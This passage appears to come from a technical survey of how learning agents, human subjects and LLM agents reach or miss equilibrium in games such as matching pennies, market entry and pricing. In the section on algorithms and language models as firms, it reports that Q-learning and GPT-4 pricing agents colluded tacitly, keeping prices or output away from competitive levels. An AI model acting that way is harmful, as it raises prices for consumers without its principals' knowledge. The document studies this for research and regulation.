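The average stays close to one half while the player becomes steadily easier to exploit. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that in zero-sum games whose equilibrium uses every action, multiplicative weights moves play away from the equilibrium and towards the boundary, where some actions have almost no probability. This also happens with some shrinking step sizes and in networks of more than two agents. They object to the common description of such rules as "converging to equilibrium".

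The averages can converge even if the step size stays fixed. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019) proves this for gradient descent, a related rule, in zero-sum games with two actions per player. Total regret grows in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so regret per round shrinks toward zero.

In these calculations, each agent responds to its opponent's probabilities, but in a real game it sees only whether the opponent chose heads or tails. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras, 2021) analyses agents that respond to the actions played. Their strategies also leave the equilibrium, and in the limit they play pure strategies with probability 1. Since matching pennies has no pure equilibrium, an observer would see long runs of heads and of tails. The total number of heads over the whole session might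 match the equilibrium prediction even though the order of the choices would contradict it.

### Making the last round converge

A small change to the rule can bring the current strategies to equilibrium too. In optimistic multiplicative weights, an agent replaces the last payoff uₜ₋₁ with 2uₜ₋₁ - uₜ₋₂, as if the latest change in payoffs will happen again. The agent therefore starts to reverse its shift in strategy before its opponent has fully responded. In matching pennies with a step size of 0.3, when both players choose heads with probability close to one half, the standard rule increases their distance from equilibrium by about 4 per cent per round, while the optimistic rule reduces it by about 5 per cent.

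Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, proved that the strategies themselves converge under this rule in zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium. Orabona (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update*, removed the uniqueness condition and extended the result to a wider class of two-player zero-sum problems. His proof requires every action to start with positive probability and the step size to be constant and small enough. In matching pennies with a stake of 1, any step size below one third is small enough.

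Convergence can still take a very long time. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) contrasts the averages under this rule, whose error shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T rounds, with the last round, for which no single rate holds across all games. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) explains the delay for games with a single equilibrium that uses every action. When that equilibrium gives some action a very small probability, the agents spend many rounds near the boundary of the strategy space, where the rule makes very little progress towards equilibrium. The number of rounds required can grow exponentially with 1/δ, where δ is the smallest probability in the equilibrium.

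Lazarsfeld and colleagues also show that being hard to exploit is different from being close to equilibrium. In games with two actions per player, the rule reaches a round in which neither player could gain much by switching, and they bound how long this takes without knowing the payoffs. No such bound exists for the distance between the players' probabilities and the equilibrium probabilities. Exploitability is what matters for a poker program, but this distance matters more for predicting how often one agent will choose an action.

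These results show that equilibrium describes individual agents in a zero-sum game provided that both players use the optimistic rule, take small steps, and learn what every action would have earned against the other's current action probabilities. An LLM agent that sees only its opponent's last move is not guaranteed to meet any of these conditions.

### Games in which learning misses Nash equilibrium

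Outside zero-sum games, even the averages may not converge. Lloyd Shapley gave an example in 1964, using a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner earns 2, the loser earns 1, and both earn nothing if they choose the same action.

Both players use fictitious play, so each plays the best response to the frequencies of the other's past actions. Suppose the first player starts with rock and the second with scissors. The second player would do better with paper, so it eventually switches. The first player then moves to scissors, the second to rock, and so on through all six combinations that give either player a payoff. Each run on one combination lasts about two and a half times as long as the run before, because the frequencies cover an ever longer history. At the end of any run, about 61 per cent of all rounds so far belong to that run, so the averages keep swinging too.

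In the game's only Nash equilibrium, each player uses each action a third of the time and gets an average payoff of 1. In the long run, the cycling players never average less than about 1.28, because they avoid the combinations with zero payoff. Their regret per round also goes to zero, so they are learning even though they don't reach equilibrium.

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proved that the difficulty extends beyond fictitious play. A learning rule is uncoupled if an agent's adjustments can depend on its own payoffs and on everyone's behaviour, but not on the others' payoffs. This covers nearly every rule an agent could follow without knowing what the others want. Hart and Mas-Colell constructed a family of games with three players and two actions each, and showed that no smooth, deterministic uncoupled rule reaches Nash equilibrium in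 all of them. Uncoupled rules can, however, lead to correlated equilibria.

Random experimentation can bring agents to equilibrium despite the theorem, but it can take a very long time. In a later paper, Hart and Mas-Colell described an uncoupled rule that finds a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. An agent repeats its action if no agent changed its action between the last two rounds and its own action was a best response. Otherwise it picks an action at random. In the entry game with 20 agents, some group of eight agents would have to be the only entrants two rounds in a row by chance, which would take nearly nine million rounds on average. So a proof that agents eventually converge doesn't show that they will be in equilibrium when we observe them.

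Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, reached a more favourable conclusion by assuming much more capable agents. Each player starts an infinitely repeated game with beliefs about the strategies the others might use, updates them by Bayes' rule, and always maximises its expected discounted payoff. Kalai and Lehrer proved that the players learn to predict what will happen, and that their play comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. This equilibrium may be very different from an equilibrium of a single round, because players in a repeated game can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish defection.

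The proof requires each player's initial beliefs to give positive probability to everything that has a positive probability of happening. This is harder to satisfy than it sounds. Suppose a player thinks its opponent is tossing a coin of unknown bias, and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the coin is in fact fair, the share of heads will converge to exactly one half, an outcome the player's beliefs gave zero probability. The player would still learn to predict this opponent well, even though the condition fails.

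Nachbar (1997) analysed a deeper problem that arises with strategic opponents. Suppose two programs play matching pennies, and each expects the other to follow one of the patterns on some list. Each program's best response is to identify the other's pattern and beat it. But doing so may produce a pattern that is not on the other program's list, and adding that pattern to the list changes the best response again. Two developers could avoid the problem by giving each agent a reasonably accurate description of the other, but agents that meet as strangers on an open platform lack such descriptions.

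### Sorting in the entry game

The entry game is one where simple learning does lead individuals to equilibrium. Duffy and Hopkins analysed agents that use Erev and Roth's reinforcement rule and see only their own payoffs. If agent i currently enters with probability yᵢ, one round changes this probability, on average, by an amount proportional to

yᵢ(1 - yᵢ) · r(c - 1 - Σⱼ≠ᵢ yⱼ).

The part after the dot is the agent's expected gain from entering instead of staying out. The whole expression closely resembles the replicator equation, with one agent's probability of entering in place of a population share.

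Duffy and Hopkins first rule out endless cycles by finding a quantity that rises along the average path whenever the agents' probabilities are changing, so the agents must settle somewhere. They then show that every mixed equilibrium is unstable. For example, suppose all 20 agents enter with the equilibrium probability of 0.395, and then one rises to 0.495 while another falls to 0.295. The expected total is unchanged, but the first agent now expects only 7.4 others in the market, so it earns 0.1r more by entering than by staying out. The second expects 7.6 others and would earn 0.1r less by entering. The first agent therefore learns to enter still more often and the second less often. Random variation in play will inevitably create such differences, so with probability one the agents end up in a pure equilibrium, where some always enter and the rest always stay out. The proof requires a capacity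 that isn't a whole number.

The same equations explain why the total reaches equilibrium before individual agents do. Close to the mixed equilibrium, an error in the total shifts every agent's incentive in the same direction, whereas a difference between two agents affects only their own incentives. With 20 agents, the total returns to equilibrium 19 times as fast as differences between agents grow. *On a PDE model for Learning in Stochastic Market Entry Games* (Bou Dagher, Perepelitsa and Zatorska, 2026) models the distribution of agents' tendencies to enter and similarly finds that the average approaches capacity faster than the agents sort, although its derivation treats the agents as statistically independent. An experiment that stops early could therefore find the total at equilibrium but not the individual agents, even if every agent is moving toward an equilibrium.

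Duffy and Hopkins also proved that sorting should occur under stochastic fictitious play, in which agents also learn from what the other action would have paid. Agents that keep making occasional mistakes end up close to a pure equilibrium instead of exactly at one. They tested both predictions on nine groups of six students, who each played 100 rounds of the same game. Staying out paid $8 and entering paid $8 + 2(2.1 - m), where m is the number of entrants, so exactly two players enter in a pure equilibrium. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each player enters 22 per cent of the time, for an average of 1.32 entrants.

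Players in three groups learned only their own payoffs and didn't know they were playing against anyone. Players in another three knew the payoff rule and, after each round, saw how many players had entered. Those in the last three also saw each other player's choice. Duffy and Hopkins measured sorting with the Gini coefficient, an index of inequality. Here it is zero if all six players enter equally often and 0.67 if the same two players make all the entries.

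| What the players saw | Gini, all 100 rounds | Gini, last 50 rounds | Gini, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Payoff rule and number of entrants | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus each player's choice | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Six players who entered at random would have a Gini coefficient of roughly 0.3 over ten rounds, so the last column somewhat exaggerates the sorting. The individual records are more direct evidence of sorting. In one of the groups that saw everyone's choices, the same two players entered in every round from round 54 to the end, and the other four stayed out. Another such group was fully sorted for the last 15 rounds. The third was fully sorted only from round 63 to round 69, and two of its players were still switching at the end.

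Neither learning model predicted the effect of this information. A player's payoff depends on how many others enter, so it shouldn't matter which ones do. Yet the groups that saw individual choices sorted fastest, while those that saw only the number of entrants ended further from sorting than those that saw only their own payoffs. One possible reason is that a player whose choices are visible can build a reputation for always entering. Duffy and Hopkins found one clear instance, in which three players competed for the two places. Their average payoffs fell to $6.20 over ten rounds, and one eventually gave up. The experiment is good evidence that the learning models are incomplete, but the evidence for this explanation is weak because there were only three groups in each condition and one such contest.

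Collins, James and colleagues (2017), in *Price-Setting and Attainment of Equilibrium*, interpret their own entry data similarly. Entry totals in their groups of five were volatile, and they found cycles in these totals rather than noise around an equilibrium. They take these cycles to be part of the path towards a pure equilibrium. Groups converged faster on the number of entrants that competition should produce when entrants could set their own prices after entering than when the number of entrants determined the price.

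These results overturn part of the case for the population view. In the earlier entry experiments, either the capacity kept changing or play stopped after 20 rounds, so individuals had little chance to settle into entering or staying out. When the game stays the same and players get enough feedback, some groups do reach an equilibrium in which each player behaves as the theory requires. But the theory still can't predict, before play begins, which players will enter.

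### Algorithms and language models as firms

Learning can also take agents away from the equilibrium of a single round. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated firms that set prices by Q-learning. A Q-learning program estimates the long-run profit from each price, given the prices in the previous round. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries others, less often over time. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, the programs typically settled on prices well above the one-round equilibrium, although they had no instructions to collude and did not communicate.

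High prices alone could mean that the programs had failed to learn that undercutting pays. Calvano and colleagues therefore waited until play had settled and forced one program to cut its price for one round. The other program responded by cutting its own price, and this punishment usually made the deviation unprofitable. Over the next several rounds, both returned to roughly their earlier prices. This is strong evidence that the programs had learned strategies that make high prices stable in the repeated game. The price record couldn't have shown this by itself, because programs rarely carry out a punishment that deters undercutting.

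Language models need far fewer rounds. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds, and prices rose above the competitive level. Prices were lower, but still above the competitive level, when the prompt included a reminder that pricing below the competitor usually sells more units.

*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* tested the same model against different kinds of opponent. Each firm chose how much to produce and how much to invest in reducing its costs. The agents saw past prices, total production and their own results, but not the equations that determined them.

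| GPT-4's opponent | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Always plays the Nash equilibrium | 3 | GPT-4 reached equilibrium production and investment in every run |
| Plays the best response to the previous round | 3 | Average prices within about 1 per cent of equilibrium |
| Another GPT-4 agent | 9 | Average prices from 10 to over 80 per cent above equilibrium |

When two GPT-4 agents competed, investment stayed fairly close to its equilibrium level, but production sometimes fell to half its equilibrium level. The paper concludes that the agents were deliberately restricting output. It argues that they had found the best level of investment, and that two best-responding firms would have returned to equilibrium production in about three rounds from every state the agents reached.

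Forcing one agent to raise its production for a round, and then watching the other, would have given stronger evidence than either argument. The best investment was always the maximum allowed, which is easier to find than an intermediate level of production. The speed at which best-responding firms would have reached equilibrium does little to explain why GPT-4 didn't, because a model can learn the right output against a fixed opponent and still struggle when its opponent keeps changing.

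The experiments with five firms of different sizes make it less likely that some of the agents were simply incompetent. The four larger firms produced less than their equilibrium amounts. The smallest produced more, which is a sensible response to high prices for a firm too small to affect them much. When programs that played best responses replaced the two largest firms, the market price came close to equilibrium. Regulators might therefore need to control only the biggest agents in a market, but the experiments used only three runs per condition and a model that was old by 2026.

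Yao and colleagues did disturb their agents' play, in experiments with Gemini Pro. They fitted a model in which each agent puts some weight on the others' payoffs. This weight dropped to nearly zero as soon as an opponent defected, and it also declined as the last round approached. Both patterns suggest that the agents were responding to the structure of the repeated game. The second differs from GPT-4's behaviour in Akata and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma. However, Yao and colleagues derived the model partly from the agents' written reasoning, and the cooperative prompt in the resource game told agents to punish opponents who exploited them.

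Their resource game also shows a limitation of regret. When both agents cooperate by bidding 0.1, each earns 0.9, much more than equilibrium players would. But the best bid against an opponent that always bids 0.1 is about 0.35, which earns 1.21, so each cooperating agent has a regret of 0.31 per round. This calculation assumes that the opponent would have kept bidding 0.1, but an opponent that punishes high bids would not have. Agents with vanishing regret couldn't sustain this cooperation, so no-regret learning is the wrong model for LLM agents that do.

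When more than two LLM agents played Yao and colleagues' resource game, they approached the best joint result if they could observe each other's bids, but not if they saw only the total. Seeing individual choices helped these agents cooperate and avoid a one-round equilibrium, whereas in Duffy and Hopkins's entry game it helped people reach one. Standard learning models that use only an agent's own payoffs and the total would miss both effects, because in both games an agent's payoff depends on the others only through their total.

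## Whether individual errors cancel out or add up

Even when individual agents don't reach equilibrium, their combined behavior can still match the equilibrium prediction if their errors offset each other. Whether the errors offset depends on how one agent's choice changes the others' incentives and whether the agents tend to make the same error at the same time.

### Substitutes and complements

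Actions are strategic substitutes if an agent finds an action less attractive when others do more of it, and strategic complements if the agent finds it more attractive. For example, entering a crowded market involves substitutes, and joining a stag hunt involves complements. Fehr and Tyran (2005) observe in *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes* that firms competing on price often face complements, because a firm has reason to cut its price when its rivals do. Firms competing on quantity typically face substitutes.

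Haltiwanger and Waldman (1985), in *Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality*, analysed groups in which some agents are better than others at predicting what everyone will do. When actions are substitutes, the better predictors gain by doing the opposite of the naive agents, which offsets their errors. When actions are complements, the better predictors gain by acting similarly to the naive agents, which adds to the errors.

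The entry game with 20 agents and a capacity of 8.5 shows how much individual errors can be offset. Suppose 12 agents are naive and enter at a fixed rate, while the other eight know that rate and use the same best response to it.

| How often the naive agents enter | Average entrants if all 20 were naive | How often the rational agents enter | Average entrants with 12 naive and 8 rational |
|---|---|---|---|
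| 30% | 6 | 56% | 8.1 |
| 60% | 12 | 4% | 7.5 |
| 90% | 18 | never | 10.8 |

In the first two rows the average is close to the 7.9 of the symmetric equilibrium, although most agents ignore the capacity. In the last row the rational agents have all left, so they cannot adjust any further.

It isn't enough for the agents' beliefs to be right on average. Haltiwanger and Waldman (1989) found in *Rational Expectations in the Aggregate* that models in which only the average expectation is correct typically have systematically different equilibria from models in which each agent's expectations are correct. Suppose ten of the 20 agents expect 5 entrants and the other ten expect 15. The first ten enter and the rest stay out, so there are 10 entrants, which matches the average expectation. But each entrant earns 1.5r less than it would by staying out.

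### Fehr and Tyran's price experiments

A small example shows why one rational agent matters more under substitutes. Four firms set prices, and the equilibrium price has just fallen by 12.5. An adaptive firm expects the others' average price to stay the same as in the last round. A rational firm predicts the adaptive firms' prices correctly. Each firm sets its price 0.8 times as far from equilibrium as it expects the others' average to be, in the same direction under complements and in the opposite direction under substitutes. The table shows how far the average price is from the new equilibrium.

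| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements, four adaptive firms | 10.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| Complements, three adaptive and one rational | 9.5 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Substitutes, four adaptive firms | -10.0 | 8.0 | -6.4 | 5.1 |
| Substitutes, three adaptive and one rational | -5.5 | 1.8 | -0.6 | 0.2 |

Fehr and Tyran ran a similar simulation with the payoffs of their own experiment. With three adaptive players and one rational player, prices took 11 rounds to adjust under complements and 2 under substitutes. With four adaptive players, prices took 12 rounds in both cases.

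*Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction* (Fehr and Tyran, 2007) describes an experiment in which 76 students played in groups of four for 30 rounds. In each round, every player chose a price from 1 to 30 and predicted the average price of the others. Halfway through, the experimenters handed out new payoff tables that lowered the average equilibrium price from 25 to 12.5. Everyone knew about the change before choosing again, and changing a price cost nothing. Ten groups played with complements and nine with substitutes. The equilibrium and the payoff lost from a given mistake were the same in both conditions.

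| After the change | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Average price in the first round, compared with equilibrium | 6.6 above | 1.2 below |
| Rounds in which the data reject equilibrium prices | the first 8 | none |
| Players choosing exactly the equilibrium price in the first two rounds | 23% | 67% |
| Players with rational expectations | 26% | 49% |

In both treatments, players chose prices very close to the best response to what they expected, but their expectations differed between treatments. In the first round after the change, players facing complements expected prices 8.0 above equilibrium, compared with 0.9 for players facing substitutes.

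These results support Haltiwanger and Waldman's prediction about the speed of adjustment, but not quite their explanation for it. If rational players had offset the errors of adaptive ones, almost no one should have chosen the equilibrium price right after the change, but two thirds of the players facing substitutes did. So the average matched equilibrium largely because most individuals did, which is better evidence for the individual reading than for the population reading.

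Fehr and Tyran suggest that people correct an error more readily when it is easy to notice and expensive. In the four-firm example with one rational firm, an adaptive firm's first prediction is wrong by about 3 under complements and by more than 16 under substitutes. The kind of interaction may therefore affect both how many individuals make errors and whether those errors cancel out or add up.

The size of the effect is less certain. *The Effects of Focal Points and the Strategic Environment* (2018) argues that the payoff tables in such experiments made some prices stand out, and did so differently in the two treatments. Changing those focal points reduced the difference in initial adjustment by 59 per cent. The remaining difference seemed to arise because players facing substitutes saw fewer strategies as viable.

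Under complements, a group can also do much worse than its members would separately. Fehr and Tyran's review describes an earlier experiment on money illusion, the mistake of judging a sum of money by its face value instead of what it will buy. When each person played with three computer programs that responded optimally, prices adjusted quickly, so individual money illusion was small. In groups of four people, prices adjusted slowly, and the players' income fell by roughly half while prices were out of equilibrium. Many players apparently kept their prices high because they expected others to. *Bounded Rationality and Strategic Complementarity in a Macroeconomic Model* reports the same pattern in theory, where small departures from rational expectations have small effects until complements magnify them.

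The damage can also be permanent. In another of Fehr and Tyran's games, one equilibrium paid everybody more in real terms, while another had higher prices and payoffs with higher face values. Groups whose payoff tables showed real values soon reached the better equilibrium, but those whose tables showed face values moved slowly to the worse one and stayed there. Some players tried to pull their group out by setting very low prices, but this was costly and they gave up.

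A researcher can't always tell from the payoffs whether agents' actions are substitutes or complements. Fehr and Tyran designed their game so that the equilibrium was also the best joint outcome, because players in pilot experiments had tried to keep prices high together. People who cooperate only if others do turn a game into one of complements, even when the payoffs don't make it one. This may apply to the GPT-4 firms in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, which competed on quantity but together produced less than the equilibrium quantity. If each firm held back because the other did, their departures from equilibrium may not have cancelled, even though the payoffs made their quantities substitutes.

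### Correlated choices

Let Xᵢ be 1 if agent i enters and 0 if it stays out, so the number of entrants m is the sum of the Xᵢ. If every agent enters with probability p, each Xᵢ has variance p(1 - p). The variance of a sum equals the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. There are N(N - 1) ordered pairs, and if any two agents' choices have correlation q, each pair has covariance qp(1 - p). Therefore

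Var(m) = Np(1 - p) + N(N - 1)qp(1 - p) = Np(1 - p)[1 + (N - 1)q].

The mean, Np, doesn't depend on q. The table gives the standard deviation for the 20-agent entry game, where p is 0.395, and for the version with 2,000 agents and a capacity of 850.

| Correlation q | 20 agents (mean 7.9) | 2,000 agents (mean 849) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 2.4 | 101 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 443 |
| 1 | 9.8 | 989 |

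When q is 1, all 20 agents enter together in 39 per cent of rounds and nobody enters in the rest. Small correlations have a greater effect in larger populations. A correlation of 0.01 would be almost impossible to detect between two agents, but it makes the total for 2,000 agents more than four times as variable as it would be if they acted independently. With a correlation of 0.2, the share of agents that enter varies as much as it would among five independent agents, and adding more agents barely reduces that variation.

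When agents' choices are correlated, the average number of entrants can also be correct without agents earning what equilibrium predicts. With 20 agents and q at 0.2, when an agent enters, 9.8 others also enter on average, and it earns 2.3r less than it would by staying out. When it stays out, only 6.0 others enter on average, so it would have earned 1.5r more by entering. Its regret is about 0.9r per round, so the population isn't even in a coarse correlated equilibrium, although its average of 7.9 entrants matches the Nash prediction exactly.

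Negative correlation between agents helps their errors cancel out. In the rota with eight entrants at a time, the average correlation between two agents is -1/19, which is just enough to keep the total constant.

### Why copies of one model might err together

Two copies of a model with the same prompt have the same probabilities, but that alone doesn't correlate their choices. If each copy enters with probability 0.395 in every round and draws its own random numbers, the correlation q between their choices is zero. Their choices become correlated when something they share, such as a record of recent attendance, changes their probabilities together. Suppose every copy enters with probability 0.6 after a quiet round and 0.2 after a crowded one, and half the rounds are quiet. The shared probability has a variance of 0.04 and each choice has a variance of 0.24, so q is 0.04/0.24, or about 0.17.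 If every copy instead enters after a quiet round and stays out after a crowded one, q is 1.

Foster's results suggest that copies of a reasoning model can behave almost identically. When two options were equally good, for instance, Gemma 4 chose based on the order in which they were listed, so a thousand copies with the same prompt would all have made the same choice.

Copies of the same model don't always act alike, however. In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 bet against each other for 40 rounds. Two copies with identical information should have ended with equal wealth, but they did in only two of the four runs that Qian could score. The copies tended to bet everything on one outcome, so betting differently in a single round could permanently ruin one of them.

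Most measurements of correlated errors come from questions with right answers, not from games. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Two related Llama models did so 97 per cent of the time on one benchmark, and two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, did so 99.9 per cent of the time. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, so greater accuracy may not make models' errors more independent.

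The same pattern appears in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. If 15 models were each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right on more than 99 per cent of questions. In the paper, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but voting couldn't identify which one.

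These figures don't translate directly into a value of q. They compare different models, not copies of one model, and agreement on a fixed set of questions may reflect a shared bias instead of choices that move together from round to round. A shared bias shifts the average, while correlation as the formula defines it widens the spread without changing the average. A forecast of a population needs to allow for both. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling*, which uses one LLM for each group of travellers, rules out this correlation by assumption. It has every traveller draw a route independently from the group's mixed strategy, but drivers who follow the same navigation app might not choose independently.

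### LLM agents in the El Farol problem

Zambrano's *The Interplay Between Analytics and Computation in the Study of Congestion Externalities* showed that attendance in Arthur's original bar simulation comes to resemble a mixed Nash equilibrium. LLM agents in a similar game have done less well by at least one standard. Mori and Johnson ran 43 experiments and suggest that larger models overloaded the system more often than smaller ones because they reason more alike.

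Their benchmark agents, which request a unit with probability C/N (capacity divided by the number of agents), are not in equilibrium. An agent that requests a unit wins 1 point if total requests are within capacity and loses 1 if they exceed it. An agent that doesn't request wins 1 if the others overload the system and loses 1 otherwise. Requesting therefore wins if at most C - 1 of the others request, and abstaining wins if at least C + 1 of them do. If exactly C others request, the agent loses either way. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, requesting and abstaining must be equally likely to win.

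For N = 3 and C = 1, this requires (1 - p)² = p², so p is 1/2. The probability of overload is 3p²(1 - p) + p³, which is 50 per cent. For N = 4 and C = 2, it requires (1 - p)³ + 3p(1 - p)² = p³, so p is about 0.653. The probability of overload is 4p³(1 - p) + p⁴, which is about 57 per cent.

| | Overload with Mori and Johnson's benchmark agents | Overload in the symmetric mixed equilibrium | Overload with LLM agents |
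|---|---|---|---|
| N = 3, C = 1 | 25.9% | 50% | 25% to 89%, when all three agents had the same personality prompt |
| N = 4, C = 2 | 31.25% | 57% | 53.8% (smaller models), 72.5% (larger models) |

The smaller models were thus quite close to the equilibrium rate. Mori and Johnson chose their benchmark for safety and acknowledge that it doesn't maximise payoffs, but the prompt told the agents to maximise them. Agents that follow their instructions may still overload a power grid more than half the time, so the payoffs are as much a problem as the models.

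Even the 72.5 per cent figure doesn't refute Nash equilibrium. With four agents and two units, it is an equilibrium for exactly two agents to request in every round, which never causes overload. It is also an equilibrium for exactly three to request, which always does. (None of the three could gain by leaving, because the remaining two would then be within capacity and the one that left would lose a point anyway.)

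Correlation probably did not cause the overloads. In the runs where all three agents had the same personality, Mori and Johnson measured how closely the agents' sequences of choices moved together. Their index implies a typical correlation of about 0.06 to 0.14, compared with about 0.19 in a control group that tossed coins, where any correlation was due to chance. The agents requested too often. Three independent agents that each request a unit 80 per cent of the time would overload a one-unit system in 90 per cent of rounds, about the same as the 89 per cent that Mori and Johnson found among agents with the "optimist" prompt. Cautious agents had the lowest overload rate, 25 per cent. The prompts gave the agents a shared bias, and errors in the same direction add up even if they are independent from round to round.

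The comparison between larger and smaller models is weak evidence because Mori and Johnson varied the number of agents, the capacity, the personalities and the method of adding randomness along with model size. They also report no significance tests.

Some of their figures are also hard to reconcile. With four agents and two units, every overload involves at least three agents, so an overload rate of 72.5 per cent means that the average agent took part in overloads in at least 54 per cent of rounds. They classify 19 of the 20 agents in their four-agent runs with large models as "aggressive". These 19 are among 42 aggressive agents, which on average took part in overloads in only 21 per cent of rounds. Even if the other 23 took part in none, the 19 would average at most 46 per cent. If both results come from the same runs, at least one is wrong.

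### Conventions and collective bias

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied a game of pure complements. In each round, two LLM agents from a larger population each chose a name from a list. They earned points for choosing the same name and lost points otherwise. Each agent could see only its own recent interactions. Whole populations settled on a single name without central coordination.

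Populations settled on some names much more often than others, even though agents showed no preference when tested alone. A small bias in how agents respond to disagreement could explain this. Suppose 24 agents start out evenly divided between two names, and whenever two agents disagree, one of them adopts the other's name. If disagreements end in favour of the second name 55 per cent of the time, the whole population adopts that name 92 per cent of the time. With 200 agents, it almost always does. Testing each agent's first choice would not reveal this bias, because it appears only when agents disagree.

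Once agents settle on a name as their convention, every agent plays a best response, so Nash equilibrium describes individuals and the population equally well. This would be true of any name they settled on, so forecasting which name will win requires knowing how agents respond to each other. A small error about those responses could make the forecast for a large population completely wrong. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli found that a committed minority could make the rest of a population change its convention.

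### A mean-field model that could not be tested

Mean-field models, such as the large-population version of quantal response equilibrium, usually predict that a population's average behaviour changes smoothly as incentives change. Qian tried to test such a prediction on groups of 20 copies of Claude Opus 4.8, after publishing the predictions and the rules for judging them.

Each agent repeatedly chose one of 16 positions, numbered 0 to 15. One reward rose steadily from zero at position 0 to a peak of 12g at position 12, and only position 0, the target, gave a separate bonus of γ. Agents also earned a reward for choosing the same position as their neighbours, so their choices were partly complements. Each agent saw the positions under its own random labels, so a shared preference for a particular label could not draw the agents together.

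The theory predicted that the population's average distance from the target would be proportional to Vg/γ, where V is the variance of the agents' positions. This prediction requires the agents to stay spread out, and Qian had decided in advance that V must be at least 5.31, a quarter of its value when agents are spread evenly. V was below this threshold in all 72 runs, with a maximum of 4.85 and a median of zero, so the runs could neither confirm nor refute the prediction.

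The populations moved in jumps instead. When γ was greater than 12g, all 20 agents gathered at the target in every run. When γ was much smaller, they gathered at or near the reward's peak. In between, the outcome could depend on chance. With γ at 6 and g at 0.7, seven of the eight runs ended with an average position between 10 and 14.6, and the eighth ended at 0.3. The average over all eight runs was 10.6, which doesn't show that one population went almost to the opposite end. An average over populations can therefore mislead in the same way as an average over agents.

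Qian concludes that incentives applied to such populations either switch them from one cluster to another or have no measurable effect. That is a broad claim to base on one researcher's study of one main model, in a game where agents gained by staying together and had no reason to spread out. In Qian's earlier attempt with a much smaller model, the agents scattered almost evenly and ignored the incentives. Populations that combine different models, or agents with different goals, might stay spread out enough to test the prediction.

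## How to test a model at the individual and the population level

Averaging can hide differences between agents, and it can also create a pattern that no agent follows. A researcher may mistake that pattern for a fact about individuals.

### Patterns that averaging creates

The textbook chapter *Combining Information from Multiple Participants* simulates 100 learners who attempt a task 120 times. Each learner guesses at first, then suddenly starts to improve at a steady rate. One starts improving almost at once, and another only after 80 attempts. The average of the 100 learning curves rises smoothly from the first attempt, although no learner improves this way. A 1953 experiment on rats produced almost the same pattern.

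The psychologist William Estes worked out in 1956 which curves keep their shape when averaged. A curve such as y = a + bx + cx² does, because each parameter either stands alone or multiplies something that depends only on x, but an exponential curve does not. Suppose one agent's errors halve every round and another's halve every ten rounds. Their average error falls by 28 per cent in the first round, but by only about 7 per cent a round after the tenth. The pair's learning seems to slow down, even though each agent improves at a constant rate. *How averaging individual curves transforms their shape* (2023) shows more generally that averaging exponential curves tends to produce a power curve, where progress keeps slowing. Erev and Roth's reinforcement rule also predicts that learning slows over time, so a slowing average is weak evidence that any agent uses it.

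Pooling choices from different agents causes a similar problem. Suppose ten agents enter a market in 20 per cent of rounds and ten enter in 60 per cent, and all of them ignore past rounds. In the pooled data, an agent that has just entered enters again 50 per cent of the time, and one that has just stayed out enters 33 per cent of the time. The agents seem to have habits only because an agent that has just entered is more likely to be one of the frequent entrants.

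Wilcox (2006), in *Theories of Learning in Games and Heterogeneity Bias*, showed that pooling can severely bias a comparison of learning models towards reinforcement learning and against belief learning, in which agents respond to what they expect others to do. The example above suggests that this happens because reinforcement models use an agent's own past choices, which partly reveal what kind of agent it is. Wilcox found that letting the parameters vary between agents greatly reduced the bias, even when the assumed form of the variation was wrong. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Learning and Equilibrium*, left most comparisons of learning models out of their review partly because of this result. They also cited a finding that experimental data have little power to distinguish such models.

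Researchers can avoid pooling by fitting a model to each person separately. *Comparing Learning Models With Ideal Micro Experimental Data Sets* did this for 28 people who each played a two-action game 60 times against the same opponent. A model based on players' reported beliefs fitted better than a reinforcement learning model for 20 of them. If the two models were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would occur about 4 per cent of the time. The other eight people may have learned differently, or 60 rounds may have been too few to identify their learning rule.

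### Four statistics for the entry game

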